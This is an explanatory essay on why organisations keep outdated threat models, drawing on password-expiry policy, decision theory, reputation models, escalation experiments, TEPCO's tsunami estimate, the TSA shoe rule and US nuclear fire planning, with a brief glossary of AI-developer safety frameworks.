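# Why organisations keep outdated threat models, and how AI developers revise theirs

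## What a threat model is and when it is outdated

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and with what abilities. The term is most common in computer security, but any organisation that guards against something has a threat model, even if it is unwritten. An army preparing for an invasion has one, as does a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) systems and worries about how strangers might misuse them. Threats change, and organisations often keep planning for the old ones. A threat model is outdated when it still guides an organisation's decisions but the evidence available to the organisation no longer supports it.

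A risk model is a threat model together with estimates of likelihood, severity and the effect of safeguards. For example, "someone who has stolen a staff password will log in with it from outside" is a threat model. It becomes a risk model when the organisation adds estimates of how often this happens, how much harm it does and how many such logins a second check would stop. An organisation with a correct threat model can still badly misjudge how likely the attack is.

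Official usage is looser. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, defines *threat modeling* in its glossary as a form of risk assessment that covers the attack and defence sides of a system. Its definition of *risk assessment* also includes vulnerabilities and the controls already in place or planned. Practitioners don't agree on a definition either. For *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations*, Sion, Verreydt and Yskout (2023) interviewed 13 people at seven organisations and found that some stressed the attackers and others the assets worth protecting. Most versions address four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job?

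### The password that expires

Many workplaces make staff change their passwords every few months. The FTC (2016), the US consumer-protection agency, explained the reasoning in a blog post: someone may have learned a password without its owner noticing, and a periodic change locks that person out.

This works only if three other things are true. The intruder must still need the password when the deadline comes round, the new password must be hard to work out from the old one, and users must keep choosing decent passwords even though they know each one will be short-lived. A policy that reads "change your password every 90 days" leaves out these conditions, though it is pointless unless they hold.

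Researchers at the University of North Carolina, whose work the FTC post describes, tested how easily someone who knows an old password can guess its replacement. They obtained scrambled password histories from over 10,000 defunct university accounts, whose owners had to change passwords every three months, and eventually cracked about 60% of the passwords. In 17% of the 7,752 accounts for which they had recovered at least one earlier password, knowing an old password let them guess the next one in fewer than five tries. In 41% of those accounts, an attacker who knew an old password and had a stolen file of scrambled passwords, and so no limit on guesses, could get the current password within three seconds on an ordinary 2009 research computer. People had made small changes, such as adding one to a number or swapping an S for a dollar sign. The sample leans towards weak passwords, since the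 team had to crack a password before it could study the account, but those are the passwords that the rule requiring regular changes most needs to protect.

A group at Carleton University showed mathematically that frequent password changes only slightly slow an attacker who can guess offline. They also noted that an intruder who has already broken in may have installed software that records keystrokes, which would capture the new password as the user types it. The evidence that expiry leads people to choose worse passwords was weaker. It came from surveys and interviews, and there was no controlled study when the FTC post appeared.

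Organisations turn assumptions like these into rules and budgets. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024) recounts that federal agencies, corporations and universities largely followed NIST's 2004 guideline, which advised complex passwords and regular changes. A white paper from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure information systems, gives the example of a bank that first decides to protect its online banking and transaction data against ransomware and breaches. The bank maps its fraud-detection system, pays for checks against attackers who feed the system false data, finds that the remaining risk is above what it will tolerate, and then pays for a backup across several cloud providers. Each purchase follows from the first decision about what to protect and from whom, so a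 threat the bank leaves out at that point gets no money and nobody to manage it.

In 2017 NIST reversed its advice and told organisations that they should not require periodic password changes. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) prohibit the practice and force a change only where there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. Apthorpe and colleagues checked the published policies of 135 American and Canadian colleges and universities, chosen from September 2023 rankings, and found password expiry still prevalent. *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update* (2025) also reported it on some top-ranked websites.

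### Two directions of error

An outdated threat model can keep an organisation guarding against a threat that has faded, or leave it open to one that has grown. Requiring passwords to expire is mostly an error of the first kind, but it doesn't fit perfectly because stolen passwords are still as much of a threat as ever. Only the threat from patient intruders, whom a password change would shut out, has faded.

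Many of the universities also had weaker protections than NIST now requires. Before 2017, NIST's standards required a second login factor, such as a code from a phone, only where a mistake carried high or very high risk. The 2017 version extended the requirement to moderate risk, and Apthorpe and colleagues rate universities as at least moderate risk. Most of the universities met this requirement, but some did not. Many also still relied on security questions, such as asking about a user's first car, which NIST no longer accepts because attackers can look up or guess many of the answers.

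An organisation can make both errors at once. Apthorpe and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Lee and colleagues, which found that 45% of 120 popular websites required particular types of character in passwords, for little benefit, and 75% failed to block the most common passwords. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sites must have done both.

Organisations notice more easily when they are guarding against a threat that has faded than when they are missing one that has grown. The unnecessary precautions are a small daily burden, and the people who bear it complain. A missed threat does no harm until it causes serious damage. Faded and grown threats also compete for the same budget. ISACA warns of enterprises that spend on low-impact issues while critical exposures stay open.

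### Why an old model stays in use

Seen from outside, the organisations that still expire passwords look alike. At least four different situations could lie behind the rule.

The organisation may not know the evidence. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, a public comment on a NIST draft, Hickford (2024) wrote that many security professionals he had worked with still thought NIST recommended password expiry. This is one person's experience, but it is plausible, because the 2004 advice had thirteen years to spread and the correction is one sentence in a long technical document.

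An organisation may also know the evidence and leave its threat model unchanged. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security dropped password expiry from its guidance in 2020. In *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies*, Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023) surveyed German companies eight months, two years and three years later, with samples of 52, 63 and 80. According to the summary by Apthorpe and colleagues, expiry became less common, but several companies kept it because they still thought it improved security. A company that had read the new guidance and kept expiry for that reason would be an example. *Evaluating Password Advice* (2017) raises a less innocent possibility, asking whether organisations want others to see them enforcing strong security, with forced expiry as one way to do so.

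Organisations sometimes update a threat model without changing their practice. At the Dutch organisations that Sion and colleagues studied, interviewees overwhelmingly agreed that threat models need periodic reassessment, but most of the organisations had no strict process for acting on the results. Follow-up mostly depended on each team and its priorities. Penetration tests, in which hired or in-house specialists try to break in, tended to find problems that the teams had not resolved. Even a small rule can be implemented in several places. The 2025 study of password updates describes a website that accepted a hyphen in one of its two update procedures and refused it in the other.

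Finally, the organisation may have good reason to keep the model, because the evidence for changing it is weak or the change is difficult. In 2009 NIST called expiry useful against some compromises and ineffective against others, and the North Carolina results were still to come, so an administrator who waited in 2010 was being reasonable. Advice was divided for years afterwards, and *Evaluating Password Advice* counted seven pieces in favour of expiry and four against. Some of the German companies kept expiry while they moved to multi-factor login, and others worked in industries such as finance, where other rules still required it. According to the FTC post, some organisations may also have good reasons to require password changes.

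Only two of these situations need an organisational explanation: knowing the evidence without changing the document, and changing the document without changing the practice. Ignorance has to be explained by how information spreads, and a well-founded decision to wait is not a failure. The situations can be hard to tell apart, though. A company that deliberately avoids finding out is more than ignorant, and people who would rather not revise may also say that revision isn't worthwhile. Distinguishing a reason from an excuse requires some standard for when revision is worthwhile.

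### A benchmark for when to revise

Suppose an organisation starts out 90% confident that its threat model is right. Keeping a wrong model would cause a loss of 100 units. Revising the model would prevent that entire loss but use 20 units, whether or not the model was wrong. The expected loss from keeping the model is 10% of 100, or 10 units. This is less than the 20 units needed to revise it, so the organisation should keep the model.

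The organisation now receives evidence that is five times as likely if the model is wrong as if it is right. The odds in favour of the model were 9 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the second number by five, which makes the odds 9 to 5. Confidence in the model falls to 9/14, or about 64%, and the expected loss from keeping it rises to about 36, so keeping it is no longer the right choice.

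The organisation should revise even though its model is still more likely right than wrong. Being wrong costs five times as much as revising, so the tipping point is a 20% chance of error (20 divided by 100), and the organisation should act once its confidence drops below 80%. If it starts at 90%, evidence only 2.25 times as likely under a wrong model as under a right one would bring it down to 80%.

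The answer moves with the inputs:

| Confidence at the start | Evidence against the model | Confidence afterwards | Expected loss from keeping | Cost of revising | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 90% | 10 | 20 | keep |
| 90% | five times likelier if wrong | 64% | 36 | 20 | revise |
| 90% | five times likelier if wrong | 64% | 36 | 40 | keep |
| 99% | five times likelier if wrong | 95% | 5 | 20 | keep |
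| 99% | two independent pieces, each five times likelier | 80% | 20 | 20 | about even |

Two sensible organisations can read the same study and decide differently, because one had better grounds for confidence to begin with or would find the change more expensive. The word "independent" in the last row matters because ten articles reporting the same experiment count as roughly one piece of evidence.

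The calculation ignores the possibility that a revised model may be wrong too, and that a cheap further test may be better than either keeping or revising the model. It also ignores who bears the loss. If 70 of the 100 falls on customers, the organisation's own expected loss after the evidence is about 11, which is below the 20, so keeping the model still looks right to the organisation. Damage to its reputation from admitting a mistake would raise the 20, which also favours keeping the model. In both cases the managers may be calculating correctly and still reach a decision that is bad for everyone else.

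### The vocabulary of AI risk

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Writers on AI tend to use "threat model" for severe harms in particular. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defines it as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. His own model assumes, without defending these assumptions, that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. Unlike the password rule, the model lists its assumptions, so readers know that it no longer applies if one of them fails.

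A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of the frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Several developers added new risks that year, including misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developer did not intend. Unlike their counterparts in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically set no explicit numerical risk thresholds. They therefore contain threat models but only parts of risk models, and an outsider cannot look up a developer's equivalent of the 90% or the 100.

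A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The developer makes an if-then commitment. For example, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a biological weapon, the developer tightens security and restricts how people can use the model. Deciding in advance what would count as growth in a threat helps the developer notice it, but thresholds cover only the routes to harm that somebody thought to list.

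Safeguards are the measures taken against threats. They include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, vetting users, and protecting the model from theft. None is reliable alone. Users can sometimes get round safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and Bengio and colleagues describe using layers of defence in response.

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with other available tools. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift. Some developers also consider marginal risk, which is the risk one developer adds to what other developers' systems already pose. Estimates of uplift can become outdated quickly. In a paper finalised in February 2025, Bales judged that the language models of the day probably did not substantially increase the risk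 of biological weapons spreading, and he told readers to treat the passage as a snapshot. During that year, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This does not mean the tests showed that the models gave such help. The potential harm is so large that a developer could have good reason to add safeguards even if it thought its model was probably harmless.

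## Credibility, prestige and blame as costs of revision

The benchmark for when to revise treated an organisation as a single decision-maker. In practice, someone has to propose the revision, and that person may have spent years vouching for the old threat model. Credibility cost is the loss of trust in an organisation's judgement when it admits an earlier assessment was wrong. Prestige cost is the loss of standing among peers, funders or the public when new work supersedes the work that earned that standing. The officials and experts who made the assessment can suffer both losses personally.

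### Why a reversal looks like poor judgement

Outsiders can rarely check a threat assessment for themselves, so they judge the assessor by results. Suppose half of all assessors are able, and that able assessors are right 90% of the time and poor ones 60%. Out of 100 assessors, 5 able ones and 20 poor ones will be wrong. When an assessor admits an error, an observer should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that the assessor is able from 50% to 20%, since only 5 of the 25 who were wrong are able.

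A correct assessment raises an assessor's reputation much less than an error lowers it. Of the same 100 assessors, 45 able ones and 30 poor ones will be right, so a success raises the observer's estimate of the chance that an assessor is able from 50% to only 60%.

The observer is reasoning correctly, because an error is evidence of poor judgement. How far it lowers observers' estimate of an assessor's ability depends on the difficulty of the problem and the assessor's existing reputation. If a threat is so hard to assess that able assessors are right 60% of the time and poor assessors 50%, an admitted error lowers the estimate only to 44%. With the original figures, an assessor whom observers thought 95% likely to be able falls to about 83%, and one they thought 5% likely to be able falls to about 1%. Assessors with middling reputations lose the most.

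A threat model can be right when an organisation adopts it and become wrong when attackers find a new method. Observers who can't see the evidence can't tell this change from an error in the original assessment. An official who revises at the right moment may therefore face the same penalty as one who was wrong all along, while an official who says nothing avoids it for now.

Now consider how this looks to the official. He or she bears only a share *s* of what the organisation gains or loses, perhaps through a budget or a promotion, but bears all of the damage to his or her own reputation. Let *q* be the chance that the threat model is wrong, *L* the loss from keeping a wrong model, *k* the cost of revising it and *R* the official's reputation loss, all but *q* and *s* in the same units. The official revises only if

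*s*(*qL* − *k*) > *R*.

With the figures from the earlier example (a 36% chance of error, a loss of 100 and a cost of 20), revising gains the organisation 16 units on average. An official with a one-tenth share gains 1.6 units. If the official also loses 3 units of reputation by reversing course, revising leaves them 1.4 units worse off, so they keep the model even though revising is best for the organisation.

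The organisation should act once the chance of error passes 20%, but this official waits until it passes 50%. With a larger stake of one-fifth, the official would gain 3.2 units by revising and so would revise. Handing the decision to a successor who never vouched for the old model would also help, because the successor has less to lose by dropping it.

### Where the reputation theories differ

This rule simplifies a body of economic theory about managers and investment. In *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989) showed that a perfectly rational manager could stick with a project after learning that another would do better. Earlier explanations for this behaviour were psychological, such as a need to justify the money already spent.

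In their model a manager picks one of two projects, and which is better depends on facts that a talented manager is more likely to see in advance. A manager who doesn't see them has to guess, and learns them privately when the project is partly complete. Switching projects at that point costs something but, by assumption, brings in more than it costs. Future employers see only which projects the manager chose and how they turned out. A switch proves to them that the manager found out late, which happens more often to untalented managers, so they offer a lower wage. A good result from the second project doesn't restore the wage, because the manager still found out late.

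The manager compares the gain from switching with the loss of future wages. If the loss is large enough, the manager never switches, and if it is in a middle range, the manager switches only some of the time. The loss is large where employers pay much more for talent and small where they are already nearly certain about the manager, as with the assessors at 95% and 5%. If employers could see the same information as the manager at the same time, a switch would reveal nothing new and the manager would always switch.

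The manager in this model owns the firm and bears the whole cost of persisting (*s* = 1 in the terms used above), so a larger stake makes revision more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Kanodia and colleagues also sketched an extension in which the truth can emerge at several stages and a later discovery reflects worse on the manager. In that case, a manager who would have switched early refuses to switch late. On this account, an organisation that ignored the first warning about its threat model would find it harder to act on the second.

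Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, studied agreement with other people rather than with one's own past. Managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In the model, able managers receive useful information and poor ones receive noise, and nobody knows which kind they are. They argued that copying depends on able managers tending to make the same mistakes. Two managers who disagree then both look less able, so the one who decides second has a reason to agree.

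Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this condition is needed only when prior beliefs about the investment have one exact value. Suppose everyone initially thinks an investment is 60% likely to succeed. The first manager has favourable information and invests. The second has equally strong unfavourable information, which cancels the first manager's and brings the estimate back to 60%. Success is still more likely than failure, so the second manager will probably look better by seeming to have had favourable information too, and invests. The manager would do so even if success would bring in 10 and failure would lose 20, which is an expected loss of 2.

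An official can therefore escape blame for a mistaken threat model if other organisations share it. A university administrator who dropped password expiry while other universities kept it could not have pointed to them in defence if an intruder had then got in with an old password. Copying doesn't prove that people fear for their reputations, though. Ottaviani and Sørensen contrast reputational herding with statistical herding, in which people copy because the earlier decisions of others are evidence about the right choice. An administrator could keep password expiry for either reason.

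*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models managers who want to look like fast learners. At first they exaggerate their own information and change their investments too much, because bold changes suggest they have learned something. Later they become too conservative and won't change their investments in response to new information.

These theories make different predictions about when an outdated threat model will survive. In Kanodia and colleagues' account, any switch is embarrassing, even if others are switching too. If Scharfstein and Stein are right, officials will drop a model readily once their peers do, so a whole field may hold out and then change at once. In Prendergast and Stole's theory, managers revise too eagerly when they are new and too rarely after years in post. An official's length of service and the timing of other organisations' changes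 are therefore useful evidence about which pressure is at work. In all of these theories, observers draw conclusions about the official from the decision. None of the theories establishes how often real organisations behave this way.

### What happens in experiments

*Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011) tested whether people reward consistency. In the experiment, 64 participants at the University of Bonn estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts. Everyone knew that the number was the same in both. Another 32 participants each chose one of two estimators for a third task, and earned more if the person they chose was accurate. When choosing, they knew only how far apart each estimator's first two answers were.

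Three-quarters of the principals chose the person whose two answers were closer together. The estimators had anticipated this. Their two answers differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a group of 72 people whom no principal would judge. In that second group, more consistent people were also more accurate, but consistency had no clear connection with accuracy among people competing to be chosen, which suggests that weak estimators were imitating strong ones. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017) is a later, published version of this work.

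Another experiment more closely resembles revising an assessment. Fifty-four people estimated the number of peas in a bowl, which held 3,000. The researchers told everyone that an earlier group's average guess had been 2,615, and that such averages often come close to the truth. Twenty-eight people had already written down an estimate, which the experimenter had recorded. Moving to 2,615 would have improved the estimate for 23 of these 28.

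Many of the people who had committed themselves to a first estimate hardly changed it. Only 28% of them finished within 300 peas of the earlier group's average, against 54% of those who had not committed themselves. Their final estimates were also about 510 peas further from the true number, so they earned less. The sample was small, and people may stick to a number they have written down even if they don't care how they look. Still, the experiment shows that a recorded first position can make good advice less useful, even when that position was a guess and only a few euros are at stake.

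The best-known experiment on this subject is the psychologist Barry Staw's 1976 study of escalation of commitment, which means continuing with a course of action, or putting more into it, despite bad results. Staw asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to act as a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while the others learned that a previous officer had chosen. All then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

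Students who had made the first choice themselves gave more money to the chosen division than students who had not. Students also gave more to a division that had done badly than to one that had done well. The two effects reinforced each other, so students whose own choice had failed gave the most. Staw saw this as self-justification, in which people put in more money to convince themselves or others that they had been right.

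Only part of this has held up. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people whom they recruited online, and had registered their plan in advance. The average amounts that participants gave to the previously chosen division, in millions of dollars out of 20, were:

| | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
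|---|---|---|
| The division did well | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| The division did badly | 8.41 | 6.99 |

Personal responsibility still mattered nearly as much as in 1976 (0.41 standard deviations, against 0.49). But bad results had the opposite effect from 1976, as people gave less to a division that had declined, even when they had chosen it themselves. The researchers found no sign that failure and responsibility reinforced each other. An earlier replication attempt with Polish-speaking participants had also failed. In the same 2025 article, Dhanda and colleagues could not reproduce a 2007 finding that personal responsibility makes people more willing to continue a losing bet.

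The replication supports a more modest conclusion than the one usually drawn from Staw. People who made the original choice withdrew from a failing division, but less than newcomers did. The difference was $1.4 million when the division had failed and $2.5 million when it had succeeded, so a need to justify failure can't be the whole explanation. Some of the difference may come from the design, since people who picked a division presumably had some reason to prefer it and those who inherited the choice did not.

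These experiments also provide little evidence about careers, because Staw's students were making hypothetical decisions with no future employer watching. Kanodia and colleagues' theory concerns information that the manager has and outsiders lack. In *The role of information asymmetry in escalation phenomena*, Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009) report experiments in which this asymmetry played a key role in when people escalated. They point out that organisations can change who knows what, which is easier than changing how people feel about their mistakes.

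Real cases are hard to find, as the theory predicts, because officials who hide evidence to protect their reputations also hide it from researchers. Kanodia and colleagues concluded that documented cases should be ones where disclosure no longer threatened the person's reputation, because the researcher had promised anonymity or enough time had passed. Evidence can also come out when a disaster leads to an investigation.

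### TEPCO and the 15.7-metre estimate

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast. In the 2000s the station's official threat model included a tsunami of about 5.7 metres. In 2002 a Japanese government earthquake research body judged that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off that coast, including stretches with no record of one. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. The ground around four of the six reactors was 10 metres above sea level.

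TEPCO's managers did not adopt the new 15.7-metre estimate. They asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose method the company already used for tsunami assessments, to study the question, and built no new defences while they waited. TEPCO reported the estimate to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the site and cut off power for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

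An independent inquiry set up by the Japanese parliament concluded in July 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear accident was man-made. It found that TEPCO and the regulator had both known of the tsunami danger and had put off dealing with it. It also found that TEPCO resisted new safety rules in general and thought they would interfere with running its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits.

TEPCO at first maintained that nobody could have expected a tsunami of that size. But in an October 2012 statement on reforming its nuclear division, the company said that it could have prepared better. It had been reluctant to add protection against severe accidents, meaning accidents that overwhelm a reactor's normal safety systems, because it feared that new measures would imply that its existing plants were unsafe. That could have alarmed people living near them, encouraged the anti-nuclear movement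 and helped opponents in court. TEPCO had also feared having to shut plants down until the measures were in place.

Safety improvements threatened TEPCO's credibility because the company had been assuring the public and the courts that its plants were safe as they stood. Every improvement was potential evidence against those assurances, and better improvements were stronger evidence. TEPCO also had reason to fear a shutdown. After it admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records, it had to take all 17 of its reactors out of service for checks by the following April.

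TEPCO's statement is the best reason to think that credibility mattered in addition to cost. A company worried only about money would have objected to an expensive sea wall but accepted cheap precautions, such as spare pumps and generators on higher ground. The reluctance TEPCO describes would apply to both, because either could be taken as an admission.

However, the October statement concerns severe-accident measures in general and doesn't explain the 2008 decision. TEPCO also wrote it after the disaster, when the company needed to look reformed, and may have found it easier to confess to bad attitudes than to individual decisions. Most of the fears it lists concern losses to the company, such as lawsuits and idle reactors, so they belong in *k*, the organisation's cost of revising, at least as much as in *R*, the official's loss of reputation. A manager with no personal pride at stake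 might have made the same choice on TEPCO's behalf, while the people living near the plant bore most of the risk.

The managers may also have honestly doubted the estimate, since the 2002 forecast was disputed. A careful sceptic would have asked an expert body to examine the forecast, but so would someone playing for time. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to act, but in 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling, finding that they had not had good enough grounds to foresee the tsunami. By the benchmark for revision, though, the estimate did not need to be probably right to justify acting, because even a modest chance of a meltdown is reason enough for extensive waterproofing.

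### Shoes at the airport

TEPCO did not protect against a growing threat. Fear of blame can also keep a precaution in place after it is no longer worth the trouble, as the American rule that passengers take off their shoes at airport security suggests.

In December 2001 Richard Reid tried and failed to set off explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. From 2006 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, required nearly everyone to take off their shoes. It later made exceptions for young children, people aged 75 and over, and members of PreCheck, a scheme that checks travellers in advance. The general rule lasted until July 2025.

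In an invented example, an official is deciding whether to end such a rule. Ending it would save passengers time worth 100 units a year. It would also raise the yearly chance of a successful attack by 1 in 1,000. An attack would do 10,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10 units a year, and society would gain 90 units a year overall.

The official weighs the decision differently. Ending the rule saves each passenger about a minute, and hardly any of them will know whom to thank. Suppose the official would receive 1 unit of credit for ending it, but 5,000 units of blame if an attack followed, because everyone would know who made the decision. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, the expected blame is 5 units, which outweighs the credit, so the official keeps the rule.

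After an attack with a shoe bomb, the official who had ended the shoe-removal rule would get the blame, whether or not the rule would have stopped the bomber. An official who had kept it could say that the agency had taken every precaution, and nobody would hold an inquiry into the time passengers had lost. Unlike the loss of credibility from reversing a decision, this risk of blame doesn't depend on the official having been wrong in the past. It would affect a newcomer as much as the person who wrote the rule, so replacing the official won't remove it.

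The exceptions fit this explanation. Each one exempted a group that the agency could describe as low-risk, so no official had to announce that shoes in general had stopped being dangerous. When the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, ended the rule, it cited better screening technology and its other layers of security, which implied that the rule had been right and circumstances had changed.

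The department's explanation may be true. If the old scanners could not reliably find explosives in a shoe and the new ones can, it was sensible to keep the rule until airports had the new machines, and blame isn't needed to explain why it lasted nineteen years. PreCheck is harder to explain this way, because its members had kept their shoes on at the same airports for over a decade, though the agency did know more about them. The shoe rule shows how asymmetric blame could preserve a precaution, but it doesn't prove that TSA officials were thinking about blame.

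### Can admitting an error raise trust?

Organisations often hear that they should admit mistakes early, because people trust those who do. If that is right, *R* is smaller than officials fear, or even negative, and much of the argument so far fails.

The same rules of probability that made reversals damaging can also support the advice. Of the 100 assessors in the earlier example, 5 able ones and 20 poor ones will be wrong. Suppose able assessors admit 80% of their errors and poor ones only 20%. Then 4 able and 4 poor assessors will admit an error. An observer who hears an admission should still put the chance that the assessor is able at 50%, so admitting the error does not harm the assessor's reputation. The remaining 1 able and 16 poor assessors will hide their errors, so if outsiders catch an assessor doing this, they should put the chance of ability at about 6%.

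This result depends on able assessors being more willing than poor ones to admit errors. If both groups admit errors equally often, the estimate after an admission goes back to 20%. Able assessors may be more willing because they can count on later successes to repair the damage. But the letter-counting experiment gives a reason to doubt that this difference would last. Once the participants knew that principals would reward consistency, weak estimators became consistent too. Poor assessors could similarly learn to admit errors if observers rewarded admissions.

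The risk of discovery also changes the official's decision. Let *d* be the chance that outsiders discover that the official kept a wrong model, and *X* the reputation loss if they do. Revising now avoids that expected loss, so the official revises if *s*(*qL* − *k*) is greater than *R* − *dX*. With the earlier figures and an *X* of 10, a 15% chance of discovery is enough to make revision the better choice. Officials therefore have the most reason to admit errors that would come to light quickly. This incentive is weak for threat models of rare disasters, since an official may retire before anything tests them.

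The experimental evidence weighs somewhat against the optimistic view, but it addresses a narrower question. In Falk and Zimmermann's experiments, principals preferred consistent estimators when they could see only the size of the gap between two answers. Estimators had no chance to explain that they had changed an answer because they had learned something. Falk and Zimmermann expect the preference to reverse when everyone knows that circumstances have changed, because sticking to an old answer then looks rigid or stupid. They suggest that this is why politicians work so hard to explain a change of mind. This extension of their theory is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

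TEPCO's 2012 admission can't settle the matter either, because by then three reactors had melted down, a parliamentary inquiry had published its findings, and the company had little credibility left to protect on this subject. An admission in 2008 would have given the public new information while the company was still running the plants and could still have won the lawsuits.

An organisation can help outsiders tell a changed threat from a bad assessment by publishing the assumptions behind its threat model at the start, as Bales did for his model of AI catastrophe. It can later point to the assumption that failed. In Kanodia and colleagues' theory, managers always switch when outsiders see the evidence at the same time as they do. The same openness would have exposed TEPCO's 15.7-metre estimate in 2008, which may be why an organisation with something to lose would hesitate to adopt it.

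## Expert assumptions and routines built around an old threat

An organisation can keep an outdated threat model even when none of its staff would lose credibility by revising it. They have instruments to measure the old threat, and training and plans for handling it. They may have none of these for a new threat, so they either don't record its first signs or mistake them for something familiar.

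### Blast and fire in American nuclear planning

A nuclear explosion destroys buildings with a wave of compressed air, called blast, and with heat that sets them on fire. When enough fires start at once, they can merge into a firestorm, or mass fire, which draws in hurricane-strength winds. For decades, American planners of nuclear attacks calculated the damage from blast but not from fire. *Whole World on Fire* (2004), by the Stanford nuclear historian Lynn Eden, tries to explain why.

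The fire damage that planners left out was large. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified documents, recounts Eden's example of a 300-kiloton weapon, 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. The blast would crush the Pentagon and knock down nearby buildings, but within tens of minutes fire would engulf a much larger area of 40 to 65 square miles. Eden said that, by a very conservative estimate, fire doubles the damage from modern nuclear weapons. If so, planners who ignored fire underestimated civilian deaths and asked for more weapons than they needed.

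Eden's explanation centres on what she calls an organisational frame, an organisation's settled way of deciding what counts as a problem or a solution. Before the Second World War, the Air Force's predecessor had committed to precision bombing of particular factories and bases. Its analysts therefore used blast to calculate whether a bomb would wreck a given building. By the early 1950s they had a system of Vulnerability Numbers, which rated targets by how much blast they could withstand and helped predict blast damage with considerable accuracy. The process reinforced itself because the organisation recruited people to work on problems it already recognised.

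Planners thought fire was too unpredictable to include, so they did not measure it, and it stayed hard to predict. Nuclear tests could have supplied the data, but before a test in Nevada in March 1953, the testers made one of the houses they were about to destroy highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast better. *Whole World on Fire* (Cunningham, 2005), a review of the book of the same name, repeats the physicist Theodore Postol's complaint that everything had burned down while the analysts worried about whether a nail had come out of a wall.

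US nuclear planners had heard arguments that fire damage mattered. In 1952 analysts at RAND, then the Air Force's civilian research arm, concluded that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm as far as four miles out. In 1960 the military drew up its first combined plan for nuclear war. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, and George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, objected that the planners had counted only blast. The planning staff replied in June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur", and cited Nagasaki as a city that had escaped one. Eden, following Postol, argues that Nagasaki did have a mass fire, and that its sloping valley acted like a fireplace and flue.

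In 1983 the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small, working for the Defense Nuclear Agency, concluded that planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage. Brode and his colleagues then developed a method that planners could have used, but in the early 1990s Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled the research. He thought that fire was unpredictable. He also told Eden that "fire is gravy", meaning that it only made everything worse for the enemy, so planners had no need to measure it.

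### Could planners have predicted the fires?

In *Whole World on Fire* (2005), a hostile review of Eden's book, the physicist Peter Zimmerman pointed out that nobody had a reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s. He accused Eden of alleging a conspiracy, where he saw ordinary government inertia and people working in secrecy and under pressure to do the job they had. Eden replied in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that she had argued vigorously against organisational interests as the explanation. Zimmerman apologised for misstating the size and height of the explosion in her opening chapter.

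The two disagree less about inertia than their quarrel suggests. Zimmerman's point about calculation defends the planners of 1961 well, but it leaves open why nobody had tried harder to find a method. It also can't explain why Colley stopped the research after Brode had produced one.

Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich offer a better defence of that decision in a chapter on the physical consequences of nuclear weapons. They argue that planners had an incentive to count fire, because doing so would make each weapon appear more effective. Planners also wanted to avoid unintended damage. The military spent years trying to build a tool for predicting fire, but its efforts "were all judged failures". The Defense Department had a similar experience with the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can wreck electronics. After several attempts to predict the damage to specific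 targets, it classed the pulse as a "bonus effect". A general rule against counting any effect that planners could not predict target by target would explain both omissions, whether or not the planners had spent their careers on blast.

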